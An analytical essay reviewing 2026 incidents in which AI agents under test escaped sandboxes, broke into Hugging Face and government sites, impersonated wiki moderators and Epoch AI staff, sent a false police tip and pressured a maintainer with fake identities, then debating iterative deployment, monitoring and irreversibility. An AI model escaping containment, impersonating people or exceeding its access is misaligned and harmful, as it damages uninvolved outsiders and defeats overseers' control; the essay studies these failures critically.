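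An OpenAI spokesperson said the company learned of the case only in August, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. OpenAI announced the access publicly fourteen weeks after it happened, and had known about it for at least the last three. Altman wrote that the company had not been "as fast as we would have liked" and was trying to understand events before disclosing them.

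The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said that no personal information had been accessed. That limited the harm, but it depended on which site the agent chose. If the portal had held patients' records, those patients could have gone fourteen weeks without knowing about the access. Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор* reports that Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether other government systems were affected.

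### A moderator's evenings

DseWiki, a German-language wiki about programming, is the clearest example of an outsider having to clean up after agents. From May, agents that researchers linked to OpenAI used it as a message board. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* reports that the agents also impersonated its moderators.

The real moderator noticed the spam on 2 June. According to Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki*, the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time, which took tens of hours in total. At one point the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The edits stopped on 22 June, and the cleanup took another five weeks.

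A wiki is one of the easiest kinds of website to repair because anyone can remove a bad page. But someone still has to do the work, and here it was a person with no connection to the test. The researchers believe OpenAI discovered the activity in June, when addresses associated with the company visited the site. The public learned of it from Reuters on 4 September. OpenAI said it had regarded the case as similar to misbehaviour already described in its safety reports.

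### What Anthropic's search missed

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* notes that the break-ins had gone unnoticed for months. The tests were supposed to be sealed off, but a faulty set-up had left them connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's report on the disclosure dates the faulty tests to April and says a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

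Anthropic found these cases by searching 141,000 transcripts, so many that it used an AI agent for the search. The agent missed a fourth incident. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, it dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The incident happened during a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS's agent would use three months later, had accidentally made its target unreachable, which made its task impossible.

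The same kind of fault affected other developers. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. In response to questions from *The Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. The security startup Irregular ran the tests for both Meta and Google. Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, traces the incidents to the same defects in the testing environment that had affected the other developers. When developers share a contractor, one faulty set-up can let models from several of them reach outsiders.

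Two later disclosures from Anthropic concern messages to strangers. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) says that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it. In the other, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic said it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away" from the attack, even after the model was told the people were real.

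### Epoch AI's hotline for agents

The October case at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, was detected the fastest. Trajectory Labs, a safety testing company, wanted to see what agents do when a task is impossible. It asked them to find the official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test, and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch hasn't verified this.

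On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrator credentials and confidential test records. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered the problem by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents accessed no private data.

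The first fix lasted two days at most. Trajectory Labs and Epoch agreed to continue on a local copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents realized it was a copy and reached the real site again. Further blocks also failed. From 26 October Epoch agreed to take part in more tests with internet access, so the 65,000 requests it received after that were not an intrusion in the same sense.

Trajectory Labs admits that it should have asked for Epoch's permission before the first test, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. It now recommends strict isolation for tests like this, even when they aren't about cybersecurity. It had not told the agents to hack anything or impersonate anyone. But it had given them an impossible goal and ordered them never to stop, so the test could not end in the two most harmless ways, with the agents succeeding or giving up.

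### How long outsiders waited

| Who was affected | Who made the agent | When | When the people running it noticed | How it came out | What is left to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | 11–13 July | 19 July | Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July | Credentials can be replaced; copied code and data can't be recalled |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | 18 June | August | The prime minister announced it on 24 September | No personal data taken, says the government |
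| DseWiki | OpenAI, according to researchers | May–June | Apparently June | Reuters, 4 September | Pages deleted by hand; the moderator's time is gone |
| Three organisations | Anthropic | From April | July | Anthropic, 30 July | Not reported |
| Three companies | Google | May | Not reported | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry, 18 September | Not reported |
| Philadelphia police site | Anthropic | 18 July | Not reported | Anthropic, 9 October | Nothing; the site treated the tip as spam |
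| Epoch AI | Google, according to Trajectory Labs | 20 and 23 October | By the next morning for the first event | Epoch, within weeks | No private data accessed |

The delays had different causes. Epoch learned quickly because someone was reading the transcripts during the test. At Anthropic, nobody was looking for the problem until OpenAI's disclosure made it an obvious thing to check. With DseWiki, OpenAI seems to have known for more than two months without telling the public, and better monitoring wouldn't have shortened that delay.

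The delay matters more for an outsider than for an owner. Copied files look untouched, so an organisation has no reason to change its keys or warn the people the files describe until someone tells it about the copying. During that time more people may see the data, whereas a delay after a deletion mostly prolongs the outage.

Several owners in the earlier cases recovered their data from copies held elsewhere, but copies can't undo a disclosure. Hugging Face could replace a credential and close a code change that an agent had proposed before it reached any product, but it can't fully restore the privacy of its four private repositories. In one case, an agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one on Hugging Face's site. Removing the public copy stops new downloads but can't take back any data that people had already downloaded.

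Deleting data can be worse than leaking it. Permanently losing a year of unique records, for example, is worse than leaking a table of drug subsidies.

### Harm before release

Few of these agents were for sale. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, but the version customers got had protections that the test version lacked. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have flagged the break-in as unsafe, which may be right, but they were not in place during the attack.

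Developers sensibly turn off a model's protections for these tests, because they can't otherwise learn what it could do if someone got past them. As a result, a model can be most dangerous to outsiders before its release, when few people outside the company know it exists.

Two of the cases don't fit this pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on the market when it wrote to the Philadelphia police site, although Anthropic was running it. Gemini 4 Argon launched on 13 October, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a week before its agents turned to Epoch's site. Trajectory Labs had left on the protections built into Google's service. So releasing a model with safeguards doesn't solve the problem, at least when someone tells the agent never to stop.

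Some critics blame all this on careless security by the companies and see nothing new about AI in it. That is mostly correct for the misconfigured tests, since a properly sealed environment would have contained the agents. It is less convincing for OpenAI, where the agents got around the controls, and did so again after a repair. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI itself concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the model's aims and conduct, as of security.

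### Pauses and a shelved release

The companies responded mainly by stopping model runs. OpenAI ended the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version still running. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

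On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, another of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped its sandbox. The company paused again and announced the pause the day after disclosing that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. Zvi, in *What Also Happened*, criticises OpenAI for slow disclosure but thinks it has become much quicker to act internally. The dates support the second point, since its staff let a suspicious test continue in June but in September stopped work on its best models within days.

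On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, even though the model was better at completing tasks. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, so a successor seems to have overtaken the delayed model. The September pause is probably over too, at least in part, although a new release doesn't by itself show that the company has fixed what caused it.

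Anthropic stopped its outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It has since released Claude Fable 5.2, but it is unclear whether the outside evaluations have resumed. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. Google knows about the Epoch case, but Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* says it isn't known whether the company has improved its protections.

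Pausing tests makes another incident less likely while the pause lasts and gives engineers time to repair the sandbox, but it doesn't help anyone whose data has already been copied. It also makes it harder for developers to find out that a model behaves like this before customers do.

### Who has to tell, and who pays

In several cases, someone other than the developer made the incident public. Hugging Face announced its own breach, researchers exposed the wiki, and the evaluation lab Transluce reported a failed attempt on the US Education Department's site. OpenAI told ITPro that there was no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour. By late September it was contacting third parties if its models might have got past their security, interrupted their service or otherwise harmed them, and it had notified dozens. Zvi says OpenAI left the decision to go public largely to those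 affected. OpenAI has since published a framework for investigating and disclosing such cases.

METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes. According to The Decoder, it accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early ones that would release the basic facts sooner. That would help outsiders, who can act on a brief notice before anyone knows why the agent did it. In November OpenAI gave four outside groups access to its internal systems, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

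The courts may settle some of the rest. California sued OpenAI on 17 November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that a dozen states are suing. In it, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares whoever releases an agent to the owner of a dog that bites. California is seeking civil penalties, which normally go to the state, so Hugging Face and the moderator of DseWiki might get nothing even if California wins.

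## Does learning from deployment still work when the failure is an action?

Learning from deployment has worked for some of these losses, where the owner noticed quickly, the damage stayed within one company, and engineers could see what to change. It works less well when nobody notices the harm or when other companies don't adopt the fix, and it can't work after a loss that leaves nobody able to correct anything. Defenders of the approach mostly accept that last limit, but they disagree with critics about how close AI is to causing such a loss and how much people can learn about large accidents from small ones.

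### The case for releasing and correcting

OpenAI argued in 2023 that planning for powerful AI in a vacuum was very difficult, because most expert predictions about new fields had been wrong. It therefore preferred to learn by deploying successively stronger systems. It said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. Its examples of harm were malicious users, social and economic disruption, and an unsafe race between developers. It didn't mention an agent destroying its own user's data.

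In a later statement of its principles, OpenAI based the policy on a view of how AI progresses. If powerful AI arrived in a single jump, developers could only rehearse for it and treat weak systems with outsized caution. OpenAI now explains its hesitation over GPT-2 this way. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes this history because the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative. OpenAI's 2019 report on that release supports him.

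The later statement does cover agents. Its forms of misalignment include actions on a user's behalf that have unintended bad consequences, and it suggests limiting a risky model to trusted users or constrained settings. OpenAI also concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

OpenAI's newest evidence comes from a model it trained to work for long periods. Limited internal use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole run, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the model's persistence had helped it with difficult mathematics but also gave it more chances to do things users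 hadn't wanted.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that the episode strengthened the case for iterative deployment. That seems right for this model, since a small group encountered the failures before a large one did. But OpenAI published the post on 20 July, the same day its staff found Hugging Face's credentials among files stored by other agents. Those agents had been taking a test, so a careful release schedule could not have prevented the break-in.

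The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that society usually does better by learning from errors and improving as it recovers than by trying to prevent every harm in advance. In his view, people learn to avoid large dangers by accepting small ones, and if they allow nothing new until they know it is safe, they keep the old dangers that new things would have reduced. For coding agents, the old danger is that a tired engineer with production access makes a mistake. Banning agents would not end database deletions, though nobody has measured whether it would make them more or less common.

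Wildavsky made an exception for some large harms. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. He applied this exception sparingly. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the breakdown refuted his view, arguing that accidents only show that risk is part of life.

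### What has to be true for this to work

Someone who improves a product by releasing it and correcting it relies on several conditions:

- Somebody notices each failure.
- Each loss has a limit.
- Somebody can work out the cause.
- The fix arrives before the next failure.
- The fix reaches other companies with the same weakness.
- People remain able to correct the system.

A chatbot's wrong answers usually meet these conditions fairly well. The record for agents' actions is mixed.

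People quickly notice when data they use every day goes missing, and Crane was writing to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But if an agent removes something from a folder nobody opens, the last backup that contains it may expire before anyone looks. Copying is even harder to notice because the original stays in place. One of Anthropic's models broke into another organisation's systems in January 2026, and Anthropic found out in August.

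So far, each reported deletion has affected one person or one company and its customers. These are small dangers to society, of the kind Wildavsky had in mind, but the Mac user who lost his family photos suffered a large and permanent loss. The developer can learn from his accident and other users may get a safer product, but he gets nothing unless somebody compensates him. OpenAI's argument in 2023 concerned benefits and harms to society, and a policy can be good on average while leaving particular people worse off. The moderator of DseWiki had even less reason to accept such a policy, since other people's agents filled the wiki with spam.

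Losses may also grow. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 about a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cybersecurity experts have questioned this because the internet is fragmented and such a botnet would need a lot of resources. A much smaller attack on a few widely used providers could still disrupt banks and airlines at the same time.

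Engineers have usually found the cause of a deletion quickly when it lay in the infrastructure, as when PocketOS's token allowed too much and Railway deleted volumes immediately. It is much harder to establish why a model chose to delete something, as the dispute over Amazon's Kiro shows. Engineers can limit a token without knowing why, and that kind of fix also lasts longer. Replit's separate databases protect live data whichever model the agent runs on, but developers have to check a model's caution again after each round of training. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving users' edits alone.

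Some fixes came much faster than others. Replit began separating its databases within days, although some older apps still shared one until June 2026. Railway's support staff already knew that its interface deleted volumes immediately, but the company changed this only after PocketOS lost its database. OpenAI's July repair held for a day after its tests restarted.

### Where similar failures came back

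The table follows several fixes to see whether a similar failure happened again, either at the same company or somewhere else.

| Failure | Fix | Similar failure later |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | Replit separates development data from live data | Cursor's agent deletes PocketOS's live database, April 2026 |
| A cleanup command deletes a Mac user's home folder, December 2025 | No specific fix reported; a sandbox would have helped | GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly wipes most of another Mac, 2026 |
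| DataTalks.Club's backups disappear with its database, February 2026 | Grigorev keeps other copies and tests a restore every night | PocketOS loses the backups stored on its volume, April 2026 |
| Railway immediately deletes a customer's volume, 13 April 2026 | None for eleven days, then a 48-hour delay | PocketOS, 24 April 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents get around a block on internet access, May–July 2026 | OpenAI closes the route | Agents find another route on 8 July; another model escapes on 20 September |
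| Faulty tests let Anthropic's models reach real organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic pauses its outside cyber evaluations | Trajectory Labs' agents probe Epoch AI's real website, October 2026 |

The table overstates the problem somewhat, because it can't include accidents that fixes prevented. None of the nine data losses after Lemkin's involved Replit's agent, which is weak evidence that Replit's fix has held. The later failures were also similar to Lemkin's rather than identical. PocketOS already had the separation between staging and production that Replit had lacked, and it lost its database because one token worked in both.

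Still, most of these fixes protected only the customers of the company that made them. Railway could add a delay only to its own service. Two months before PocketOS lost its backups, Grigorev published a careful account of losing his in much the same way. But a small company that rents cars through one service and stores data with another has no particular reason to read about an education website.

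A model developer is better placed to spread a fix, because many products run on the same model. When OpenAI trained Codex to leave a user's conflicting edits alone, everyone who switched to the new model benefited, even if they had never heard of the problem. But training only makes an accident less likely, while a key that can't delete storage rules that accident out.

### Who is still able to step in?

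PocketOS lost its data and its own means of recovery within nine seconds. It got the data back because Railway held a copy that the agent could not reach. If agents take over more of the recovery work, fewer people may be able to help.

Boris Tane, who has started a company based on this idea, proposes that AI agents respond first to outages and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein expects this to work well in many cases. But the agents would need standing permission to change live systems, and if an outage was too complex for them, they might make it worse before a person joined. That person would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done. Hochstein connects this with the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX crashes, as cases where complex automation behaved unexpectedly.

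In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues that competition also pushes people out of the process, and expects companies to remove the human once the human no longer contributes. Claude Code's permission prompts fit that description, since users were approving nearly all of them when Anthropic made automatic review the default. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the change probably made sessions safer, which makes the pressure to remove people hard to resist. Even if each such step is reasonable, fewer and fewer people may know how to intervene.

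### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives a precise economic argument for caution. It studies projects that cause environmental damage whose cost is uncertain. If a project is irreversible and better information will arrive later, waiting has a value that ordinary calculations miss, called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and notes that it exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

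Suppose a company might let an agent convert its only archive to a new format and discard the originals. This would save 10 units of money this year. Next year, the company would have an 80% chance of gaining another 30 because the conversion was accurate, and a 20% chance of losing 100 because records were corrupted. By then, tests and other companies' experience will have shown whether the agent is reliable.

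| | Convert now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| This year | +10 | 0 |
| Next year, if the agent is reliable (80%) | +30 | +30 |
| Next year, if it is not (20%) | −100 | 0 |
| Average total | 14 | 24 |

Waiting is worth 24, because a company that waits can decline to convert if the news is bad. Converting now is worth 14, so the company should wait. A manager who considers only next year's average gain of 4 would value waiting at 4 and convert now. The difference of 20 between the two values of waiting is the quasi-option value. The company should still convert now if this year's saving is more than 20. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, make the same point about land development, which can be the right choice now even though it is irreversible and better information may come later.

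The company could also keep the originals. The possible loss would then fall from 100 to the cost of redoing the conversion, and the company would have little reason to wait.

The calculation assumes that the information arrives whether or not this company acts. If people can learn something only by going ahead, the case for going ahead becomes stronger, as Fisher and Hanemann concede. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. But the company may learn most of this from a few exploratory wells, without building the whole oilfield, so the right amount of development depends on how quickly the information gained from each extra well declines.

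OpenAI argues for deployment on the grounds that people learn about AI mainly by deploying it. This is at least partly true of how models behave on long jobs, since OpenAI's tests had missed the failures that internal use revealed. It isn't true of most of the deletions, because the owners could have learned much of what they learned without losing anything. Railway had documented that wiping a volume would delete its backups, and engineers knew long before coding agents that a key that can delete the original data shouldn't also be able to delete the backup. Ji and colleagues put no one's data at risk when they measured how agents respond to vague deletion requests.

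### Failures that stay out of sight

The AI researcher John Wentworth (2022) makes a different objection in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He agrees that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it works well in most technical fields. He thinks humanity will probably be fine if it also works for AI, so people who worry about catastrophe should concentrate on the cases where it fails. His argument doesn't imply that iteration usually fails.

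Two of Wentworth's reasons are familiar in AI safety. Capabilities might jump suddenly, or a system might behave well to deceive its overseers. He thinks simpler failures are more certain to occur. In one example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. They stop their programs from reporting errors, and the customers are no better off. Wentworth fears that training a model on human approval has the same effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. The remaining faults are then the ones people tend to miss.

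Another failure is not knowing what to ask. He imagines someone who gets an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator and publishes the plans without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. PocketOS had a small version of this problem, because nothing had prompted its staff to ask whether their domain token could delete storage. A third difficulty is slow feedback. His example is leaded petrol, which worked well in engines but harmed people over decades.

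This objection has less force for deleted data than for most other harms. Training can teach an agent to give a reassuring report, but the files are still missing. Wentworth allows, in a reply to a critic, that market feedback can keep a field honest if enough customers can recognise problems. Database owners can usually tell that their database is gone, but they are poor at telling what an agent copied or which keys it tried before one worked. Monitors have to catch those actions, but OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. That could mean Astra misbehaves less or hides it better, which is the ambiguity Wentworth describes.

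In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) agrees that iteration towards an AI that reliably accepts correction would probably fail, but denies that it is certain to. He gives sudden jumps a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception 50%, and confusion about the goal 70%, which together leave about an 11% chance of success. Wentworth replies that people who watch behaviour to learn what is going on inside a system often aren't measuring what they think they are. Harms presents his figures as guesses, and they concern much more powerful systems than today's coding agents. They are useful mainly because they show that someone can defend iteration and still expect it to fail.

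### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that learning by trial and error has to stop at some level of capability. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that people can learn a lot from weaker systems that won't kill them if something goes wrong, but that once a system can kill everyone, nobody would survive to learn from a sufficiently bad mistake. He calls the first use of such a system the "first critical try".

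Failures in weaker systems may be a poor guide to failures in more capable ones. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only at high capability, and others to return after an early patch seemed to fix them. Developers could try to provoke such problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones and find fixes that still work as systems become more capable.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses Viking 1, a NASA lander that engineers could repair by radio, to illustrate the problem. In 1982 they sent it an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so no further update could reach the lander to correct the mistake. Deleting PocketOS's backups along with its database similarly removed the means of undoing the error, but somebody else had a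 spare copy.

His second spacecraft example concerns unfamiliar conditions. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapour leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions nobody could have fully reproduced on Earth. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics well, but still didn't know enough about this mission.

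The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, accepts that people cannot learn from a failure they can't recover from. He points out that this is true of any such failure, however unlikely, and that people can still learn from smaller failures, for example by catching an AI system in a failed attempt to seize power. People have also done difficult things correctly the first time, such as landing on the Moon, after practising in conditions similar enough to give them confidence. He and Yudkowsky agree that the important question is whether weaker AI systems are similar enough to stronger ones.

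Carlsmith also suggests avoiding the critical try. If no single AI system ever has enough power to take over, people can still respond when one fails. It is harder to keep a group of systems from having that much power, because developers may need some AI systems to restrain others, and the restrainers might cooperate with the systems they are supposed to restrain. He therefore recommends limiting their opportunities to coordinate. The July attack is discouraging on this point, because agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated found ways to communicate.

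In the discussion of *Irretrievability* on the forum LessWrong, several people thought the two sides were answering different questions. Critics such as Paul Christiano had said that developers can learn a lot from experiments before the critical try. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never denied this, and that the disagreement was over whether developers would learn enough. The record of data losses can't settle that, because deleting a database is very different from an AI takeover. The record is relevant to whether companies turn small failures into general protection, and so far they have mostly protected their own customers.

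Another participant proposed comparing how fast a system goes off course with how fast people can correct it. At PocketOS, people could not plausibly have reacted in time, however closely they were watching. Railway's 48-hour delay gave people time to undo the agent's actions without slowing the agent.

### Making room for mistakes

That delay is a practical answer to Yudkowsky and to Arrow and Fisher. Whether an action can be undone often depends on how engineers built the system, and they can change that. A company that keeps independent copies, delays deletions and restricts access keys can reverse many choices that would otherwise be final. It can then undo the damage from small accidents and still learn what went wrong.

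Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* applies the same idea to AI development in general, comparing safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers who can't guarantee that a model has the right aims may still be able to notice when it doesn't and correct the problem. OpenAI also relies on layers of protection and argues that an incident would require all of them to fail.

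Layers of safeguards help much less when the same fault can defeat several at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how far this applies to AI safety methods, each of which can fail under some conditions. PocketOS had separate environments, written rules for its agent, and backups. With a single token, the agent got past the separation and destroyed the backups, and the rules weren't enforceable. Counting the safeguards would have been a very misleading measure of PocketOS's safety.

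Reversibility has to exist before the accident, and it is unclear whether companies will build it in time. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compares OpenAI's 2023 text to an imaginary promise from ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a partial answer to him, because they delayed work on its most important models. But OpenAI began each pause after an incident, and within weeks of the August pause another model had escaped. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* supports an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown so that safety work can keep up. This would ease the competitive pressure thezvi describes, since no company would have to fall behind alone.

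### How the numbers could go

An invented example shows what these arguments depend on. Suppose each new generation of a coding agent has half the accident rate per task of the one before, but people give it three times as many tasks. The number of accidents then rises by half with each generation. Suppose also that owners can undo a growing share of those accidents.

| Generation | Accidents | Share that owners can undo | Permanent losses | Permanent losses if the share stays at 50% |
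|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 70% | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 85% | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 33.75 | 95% | 1.7 | 16.9 |

Accidents more than triple while permanent losses fall by about two thirds. This is learning by deployment at its best, although it would look like a decline to anyone who counted only accidents. If the share of accidents that owners can undo stayed the same, permanent losses would also more than triple. To keep them level at 5, that share would have to rise to about 67%, then 78%, then 85%.

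The improvement can't continue indefinitely. If one accident in ten discloses a secret, owners can never undo more than 90% of accidents. By the fourth generation there would be at least 3.4 permanent losses instead of 1.7, and that minimum would grow by half with every later generation. After that, the only way to reduce permanent losses would be to have fewer accidents, through better models, narrower access or less use.

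If each generation also has a 1% chance of a loss that ends the process, the chance of at least one such loss in ten generations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. For one company, the loss might be the destruction of its only customer records, while the loss Yudkowsky has in mind is everyone's death. The undo share makes no difference, because by definition nobody can undo this loss.

The result depends heavily on whether the 1% stays constant. If the risk halved with every generation, the total risk over ten generations would be about 2%. If it rose by half each time, as the number of accidents does, the total would be about 73%. For the risk to halve while use triples, the risk per task has to fall to a sixth of its previous level each generation, which is much faster than the improvement assumed for ordinary accidents.

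Experience is also a poor way to measure this risk. A company facing a 1% risk per generation would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten generations without such a loss, so a clean record hardly distinguishes 1% from zero. The company can learn more, without waiting for an accident, by checking what its agents' keys can delete and whether its backups would survive.
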